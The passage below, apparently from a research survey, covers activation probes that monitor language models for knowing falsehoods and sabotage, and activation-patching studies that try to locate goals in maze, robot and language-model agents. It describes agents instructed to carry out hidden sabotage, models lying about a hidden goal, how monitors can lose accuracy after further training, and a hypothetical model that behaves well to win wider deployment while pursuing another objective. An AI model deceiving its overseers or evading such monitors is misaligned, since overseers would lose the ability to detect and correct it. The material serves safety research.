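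Even a false-alarm rate just under 36% would be far too high for a monitor. The alien's low rate may partly reflect accurate answers. In the example Gupta and colleagues print, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country.

The test was also somewhat harder for the instruction-pair probe than its training. That probe was trained on incomplete statements, but Gupta and colleagues averaged its scores over entire responses, including the words that made the responses false. They limit their conclusion to these probes and this model.

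### Monitoring without isolating deception

A developer may not need a probe that isolates deception. A probe that detects something that usually accompanies deception can still be useful if it doesn't raise too many false alarms, just as a smoke detector is useful even though it detects particles rather than fire.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Telling FIBS*. They set aside intent and try to detect knowing falsehoods, statements the model believes to be false, so a true but misleading statement does not count. They collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 kinds of source, half of which contain a knowing falsehood. In nearly all of that half, something earlier in the transcript contradicts the false statement, or the truth is common knowledge, so the researchers could label the transcripts without investigating what each model believed.

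Their strongest probe is a small transformer that reads activations from many tokens and six layers, so it is not a single direction. To check an agent's work, the researchers insert a question after each step, such as whether the agent did anything the user had not requested. They insert the answers "Yes" and "No" in turn and take the difference between the probe's two scores, which cancels much of the surrounding text's effect on both.

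In the SHADE-Arena tests, an agent has an ordinary task and sometimes also an instruction to carry out a hidden one. The probe distinguished steps taken after the sabotage began from innocent steps with an AUROC of 0.987, while the best monitor that read only the text of the agent's actions reached 0.977. In the BashArena tests, the probe reached 0.980 and the monitor 0.976. The probe's advantage is small, but probes take far less compute to run.

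A harder test used two models that both deny having a certain hidden goal. The denial is a lie from one model and true from the other. With the models' written reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, so a monitor that reads only the text cannot tell them apart. The probe distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.995, flagging 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. This comparison again involves aliasing, because the model that has the goal is also the one that lies. But the researchers had trained the probe on other falsehoods, so it could not have learned to detect the goal instead of the lying.

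Whether such a monitor is useful depends first on how often deception occurs. Suppose it catches 94% of lies and wrongly flags 3% of honest responses. If it reads a million responses, of which 1,000 are lies, it catches 940 lies and raises 29,970 false alarms, so only about 3% of its alarms are correct. That can be acceptable if a slower and more accurate check follows each alarm, but not if an alarm triggers a penalty or shuts the system down.

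Developers also have to decide what they want a probe to catch, then test for it under realistic conditions. Natarajan and colleagues recommend matching the probe to a specific threat. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that even the wording of the inserted question mattered. In BashArena's long episodes, they had to ask about a hidden side task because more general questions caused false alarms. Their training data are mostly artificial, and only 5.5% of the transcripts contain written reasoning. The models in their agent tests were instructed to commit sabotage, so those results don't show how well the probe detects sabotage that a model undertakes on its own. Tests should also include the fiction, sarcasm and role-play that ordinary users request, because these set off the earlier probes.

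The signal also has to stay linked to the behaviour as training continues. Jayabahu cites work by Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) in which probes' average score outside their training domain fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning, although the training had not targeted the probes. A developer who keeps training a model therefore has to retest its monitor. A low score would mean that the monitor no longer works, whether or not the model still represents the truth.

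Gupta and colleagues argue that the evidence required depends on how it will be used. Evidence about behaviour can be enough to justify monitoring or further investigation. A safety case that must hold in unfamiliar conditions needs evidence about what causes the behaviour, including interventions and tests of other explanations. By that standard, a probe that catches lies in testing can justify a closer look at a response it flags, but we cannot certify that a model is honest because the probe flags nothing.

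Demand for monitors that read activations is growing because models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on nearer-term safety work, and reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

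## Can a model's goal be located by swapping it for another?

Researchers have tried to locate goals with activation patching. They run an agent with one goal, copy in activations from a run with a different goal, and check whether the agent now pursues the second one. Even if its behaviour changes, it is hard to tell whether the patch changed the agent's goal or something that usually accompanies that goal.

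### What counts as a goal?

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses "goal" to mean goal-directed behaviour in general. In one experiment, an agent learned to play a video game in which a coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end and often skipped the coin. This is another case of aliasing, because "get the coin" and "reach the end" had required the same behaviour throughout training.

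Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, give a definition that researchers can measure. Their simulated robot works in a scene with ten possible tasks. If $t_k$ is the first step from which the end condition of task $k$ holds for five steps or until the run ends, the executed goal is

$$y = \arg\min_k t_k$$

which is the first task the robot completes. If it completes none, the run counts as a stall.

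An experiment that swaps one goal for another can change any of four things:

| What the swap may change | Example | How to tell it apart |
|---|---|---|
| The goal named in the prompt | The words "put the bowl on the stove" | Use instructions that the robot does not follow |
| The object or place the agent is heading for | The bowl, or the spot where it stands | Move the objects |
| The next action | Moving the arm left | Start where the same goal needs a different movement |
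| A lasting objective acquired in training | Picking up bowls whatever the instruction | Keep the prompt fixed and change the training |

A reasonable test of whether a representation encodes the goal an agent is acting on is to replace its value with the one it takes under another goal. The agent should then complete the other task from starting points that need different movements.

Even the object and its location are easy to confuse. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) separates them by varying which run supplies the activations. Suppose an apple is on the left, a banana is on the right, and the instruction is to pick up the apple. The table shows which side the arm should move to after a patch.

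| Run that supplies the activations | Patch carries the object | Patch carries the place |
|---|---|---|
| "Banana", same positions | Right | Right |
| "Apple", positions exchanged | Left | Right |
| "Banana", positions exchanged | Right | Left |

The most obvious swap, in the first row, can't distinguish the two possibilities. Using comparisons like these, the study found that in the early to middle layers of three robot models, the noun in the instruction determined which object the model selected. In the middle to late layers, later text tokens carried the place to reach.

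### The maze and the cheese

An early attempt to locate a goal used a network that has no prompt. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained it to move a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese, which was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right during training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for the part of the network that steers a mouse toward cheese. Halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that roughly maps the maze. In 11 channels, high values followed the cheese when the researchers moved it. Setting one activation in channel 55 to a large positive value often drew the mouse to the matching place in the maze.

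They also replaced all 11 channels with values from another maze and checked the most probable action at the fork where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The action changed in 40% of 200 mazes if the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% if the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mostly, but not only, the cheese's location. Moving the real cheese steered the mouse better than any edit, so the network must also track cheese in other ways. An earlier post by the same team, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, reports that zeroing channel 55 weakened cheese-seeking only slightly, as expected when ten similar channels are intact.

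Mini and colleagues also computed a "cheese vector", the activations with cheese in the maze minus those without it. When they subtracted this vector at every step, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese. This looks like the removal of a desire, but other results suggest that the mouse had stopped detecting the cheese:

- In many mazes, the mouse behaved just as it did when there was no cheese.
- A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese lay within about two squares of the same position. A mouse that no longer wanted cheese would ignore it anywhere.
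- Adding the vector had no effect, which makes sense if the network already detects the cheese.

A reader of the post objected that channel 55 might only encode the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. A member of the team replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" was shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the mouse to a target that tracks the cheese, so changing the cheese's apparent location is part of changing the motivation. The channels meet that definition, but finding them doesn't explain why the mouse prefers the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others, which a developer would need to know to correct that preference. Mini and colleagues predicted the mouse's choice with 82.4% accuracy from three distances in the maze, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese", but they did not find the components that determine it.

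A contrast in the same network can also pick out the next action. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* compares two mazes that differ by one wall, so that the route to the cheese leads up in one and right in the other. Channel 121, near the end of the network, differed greatly between them. In mazes like those used in training, a very high value meant the way to the cheese almost certainly led up. When the cheese was placed elsewhere, the mouse still went up in 95% of a set of mazes with high values, but usually did not find the cheese. The channel thus favours moving up, whether or not that leads to the cheese. Altering it raised how often the mouse found cheese in the bottom-right corner from 40% to 52% of mazes. An edit can therefore help an agent reach a goal without changing any representation of the goal.

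Later work has located longer plans. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. In some of its channels, a high activation at a location means the network will push a box from there in the channel's assigned direction. These channels encode what the network will do, which is different from the objective the plan serves.

### A robot that takes instructions

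OpenVLA, the model that Srivastava and Aqlan studied, controls a robot arm using a camera image and a written instruction. It generates each action as a short series of tokens, one for each number that describes the movement. All ten tasks take place in the same scene, so only the instruction determines which task the robot should do.

For each of 159 camera frames, the researchers patched in activations from a run on the same frame with a different instruction to find where the instruction has its effect. They scored the patches as in the Mary and John task. A score of 1 meant that the first action token changed completely to match the other instruction.

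Patching the instruction tokens scored 0.94 at layer 8, 0.69 at layer 12 and 0.18 from layer 16 onward. Patching the last token of the prompt scored 0.04 at layer 8 and 0.77 from layer 16 onward. The last prompt token therefore picks up most of the relevant information between layers 12 and 16. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports a similar shift in language models that had to recall the subject of a sentence, with the effective position moving from the subject in early layers to the last token in late layers.

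Srivastava and Aqlan then tested whether edits could make the robot complete the other task. Some edits added a fixed vector, the average difference in other runs between activations under the two instructions. Others copied activations from a run on the current image, either once, before the model began generating the action, or again at every action token.

| Edit | Layer | Runs redirected |
|---|---|---|
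| Fixed vector at the instruction tokens | 8 | 12 of 18 |
| One-time patch at the instruction tokens | 8 | 12 of 18 |
| Fixed vectors at tokens after the instruction | 12 to 20 | 0 of 122 |
| One-time patch at the last prompt token | 16 | 0 of 18 |
| One-time patch at all text tokens | 16 | 0 of 18 |
| Patch at every action token | 16 | 7 of 18 |
| Patch at every action token | 24 | 15 of 18 |

Together, the fixed vectors and one-time patches from layer 12 onward redirected none of 158 runs. Each set has only 18 runs, which cover three pairs of tasks in both directions from three starting states. A result of 12 of 18 has a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 84%, and 0 of 18 is compatible with a success rate as high as 18%. The unedited model completed only 78% of its tasks, so the two best results are close to the most that any edit could achieve.

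The one-time patches probably failed because the model can attend to the original instruction again when it generates each number of the action after the first. At layer 16, patching the last prompt token changed the first number, which the model generates from that token, by 95% of the difference between the two instructions. The same patch changed each of the other five numbers tested by at most 4%. Patching all the text tokens at layer 16 doesn't stop the model from attending to the original instruction, because their activations in earlier layers still contain it.

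The successful edits do not clearly locate the executed goal either. The layer-8 vector redirected the robot through a whole task, so it changed more than the next action, but it acts on the instruction tokens and may work much like rewriting the instruction. The layer-24 patch at every action token copies late activations from a run that is about to output the other task's action, so it may transfer that action rather than the goal. At the last layer, such a patch would copy the action exactly, regardless of where the model represents the goal. The rise from 7 to 15 redirected runs between layers 16 and 24 fits this interpretation.

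### When the instruction says "not"

Srivastava and Aqlan also trained a probe to predict the executed goal. They trained it on runs with plain instructions, where any task the robot completed was the one it had been instructed to do. The goal named in the prompt and the executed goal therefore could not be told apart, except when the robot stalled.

To separate them, the researchers told the robot not to do a task, using words such as "do not" and "never". It did the forbidden task in 95 of 120 runs (79%), about as often as it completed tasks it had been told to do. The probe gave task X a probability of at least 0.73 through layer 28 whether the instruction was "X", "please X" or "not X". When the instruction was for a different task, the probability of X was at most 0.05.

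The reading for "not X" correctly predicted the robot's behavior in those 95 runs, since the robot did X. In the other 25 runs the robot stalled, but the probe-based monitor flagged all of them too. Srivastava and Aqlan conclude that the probe reflects the task named in the instruction. The 25 runs are not conclusive evidence for this, because a stalled robot might still have been attempting X. The model did encode the negation, since another classifier could detect "not" perfectly at layer 4 and with 76% balanced accuracy at layer 28. But this information had no detectable effect on which task the robot carried out. None of the ten instructions used to fine-tune the model contained a negation.

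A probe can also predict behaviour without revealing anything about the model's internal goal. In runs where the instruction changed partway through, the probe at layer 32 distinguished runs that ignored the change from runs that followed it, with an AUROC of 0.88 within pairs of tasks. A probe that used only the image and the words of the instruction reached 0.87.

The best layer to edit in OpenVLA may not be the best in other models. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, altered instructions to two other models, GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, and patched the modules that generate their actions. In GR00T N1.7, the effects were mainly in early layers at regular intervals, while in π0.5 they were in the earliest layers and a few later ones. Both models reacted strongly to reversed directions, such as "left" for "right", but comparatively little to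 the name of an object that was not in the scene. Changing the goal in the prompt may therefore change the robot's behaviour very little, which would leave little difference for patching to trace.

### One layer or all layers?

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to move through a grid to a goal square. The model saw the whole grid as text, wrote out its reasoning and chose a direction. A probe on the tokens at the end of the prompt could usually find the goal to within two squares, so those tokens contained the goal's approximate location.

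To test whether the model used this information, the researchers moved either the agent or the goal so that the right move changed, then patched activations between the two versions. They tried patching the whole grid, only the changed cells, the tokens just before the reasoning, and the tokens just after it. Patching a single layer (7, 15 or 23) changed none of the 456 actions. According to the paper's appendix, patching all layers at once always changed the action, although the main text limits this result to the grid tokens and the token just before the action. In a control where both versions called for the same move, the action stayed the same in all 144 cases.

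Arghal and colleagues conclude that the relevant information is distributed across layers. The all-layer result is weak evidence for this, because replacing the changed cells at every layer is almost the same as showing the model the other grid. Replacing only those cells' embeddings would be the same as changing the prompt, so some single-layer patch should work if the model generates its reasoning again after the patch. Arghal and colleagues tested no layer before layer 7, and by then the activations of other tokens may already contain the needed information from those cells.

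Some of the single-layer patches may have been unable to change the action. GPT-OSS-20B has 24 layers, so layer 23 is the last if the numbering starts at zero. No later layer would use its output, so patching that output on the grid tokens could not affect the action. A patch could also fail because of the written reasoning. If the reasoning already contains "move right", a patch applied after it leaves those words in place, and the model can still use them.

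### Why would a patch fail?

A failed patch might mean that the information has copies elsewhere, that the model retrieves it again from the original prompt at later tokens, that later components compensated for the change, or that the patch was in the wrong place. A transformer's structure limits these possibilities. Suppose the action is the model's next token, and a researcher replaces the residual stream after layer 7 at every token position with the residual stream from the other run. Every later layer then receives the same input as in the other run, so the model must produce that run's output.

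Copies in earlier layers could not prevent this, because later layers receive nothing except the replaced stream. Self-repair could not restore the original goal either, because no trace of it would remain. When a single-layer patch fails completely, the original information must therefore be getting around it, through positions the researcher did not patch or through tokens the model generates afterwards. The explanations still suggest different tests:

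| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Copies at other positions or layers | Patch several together | The joint patch works when separate ones do not |
| Rereading the original prompt | Block later tokens from attending to it | The same patch begins to work |
| Self-repair | Hold later components at their original outputs | The patch has a larger effect |
| Wrong place | Try the same patch elsewhere | A patch at another position or layer works by itself |

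*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) uses a form of joint patching that replaces every token up to a chosen point at one layer, so no unedited copies remain at those tokens from that layer onward.

The robot model π0.5 has a separate action module, which seems to read similar information from several neighbouring layers of the main model. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* patched the connections through which the module reads each layer. Patching the best single connection moved the arm's path just over 35% of the way towards the other target, while patching three neighbouring connections together moved it over 70%.

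The same study also confirmed a location by retraining MolmoBot, another of the models, to use only one of its 36 connections. With layer 24, where patching had the largest effect, the robot succeeded in 44.5% of tasks, close to the original model's 46.9%. With layer 12 and the same amount of training, it succeeded in 17.8%.

For OpenVLA, the best explanation is that the model rereads the instruction as it generates the later numbers of the action. Patching the last prompt token almost completely changed the first number, so the patch was in the right place for that number and later layers did not undo it. Only the numbers generated afterwards stayed the same. Blocking the action tokens from attending to the instruction would test this explanation more directly.

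In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on small models that navigate grids. They zeroed the activations of all the earlier direction words, such as "NORTH", at one layer at a time. A model trained on random walks failed at longer loops when early layers were zeroed, but was 100% accurate when the zeroing was at layer 8 or later, because by then it had collected the information it needed. In models trained to find the shortest path to a goal, accuracy recovered only gradually as the zeroing moved to later layers, and the models depended on the direction words across all 12 layers. An edit to a single late position would therefore be more likely to fail in the models trained to reach goals, although they did not test such edits.

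A patch can fail because it is in the wrong place or because the model rereads the original goal from earlier text, and the two failures can look alike. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) examines how Qwen3 models plan a rhyme. After the line "The children laughed in bliss", the researchers patched in activations from a version that ended in "joy", and the model's next line ended in "toy". In models with at least 4 billion parameters, patching the last word of the line changed the rhyme, but patching the line break after it had no measurable effect. Either the line break does not carry the plan, or it carries a copy that makes no difference because later tokens can still read the last word. Blocking attention to that word would help distinguish these cases.

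### Objectives acquired in training

Most of these experiments compare runs of the same model with different goals in its input. A goal learned in training is present whatever the prompt, so a contrast between two prompts can cancel it out, just as the contrast between Merkel and Biden cancels the components that make the model answer with a country. A learned goal also has no instruction token to edit. Mini and colleagues could change where the maze network located the cheese because the cheese's location was part of the input. The tendency to seek cheese depends on the weights that turn that location into movement, and changing the maze doesn't change those weights.

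Objectives from training may also compete with the goal in the prompt. Arghal and colleagues placed a useless key in some of their grids. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. They suggest the model learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. But the prompt also explained how keys open doors, and that alone may have led the model to the key. Removing that explanation would help separate the two influences. Similarly, OpenVLA carried out a related task from its training in 5 of 24 runs with unfamiliar instructions. For example, it put the bowl on the stove when the instruction named the cream cheese.

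To locate a trained objective by swapping, researchers could train two copies of one model to pursue different objectives, give both the same prompt, and patch activations from one into the other. The copies need to start from the same model because separately trained models may represent the same information in different directions. A third copy, trained for just as long without a new objective, would show how much of the difference comes from extra training. The two objectives would also have to call for different behaviour on the test prompts, as when the coin is not at the end of the level.

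In tests by Hollinsworth and colleagues, a probe detected a model falsely denying its hidden goal, but the probe does not show where the goal is represented or how it affects the model's other behaviour.

Successfully changing the goal in the prompt could even give false reassurance. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with misaligned goals may behave well when that is useful to it. Suppose a model completes whatever task its user names because good performance leads to wider deployment, which serves some other objective. Replacing the named task would redirect this model as easily as one with no other objective, but would leave that objective in place.
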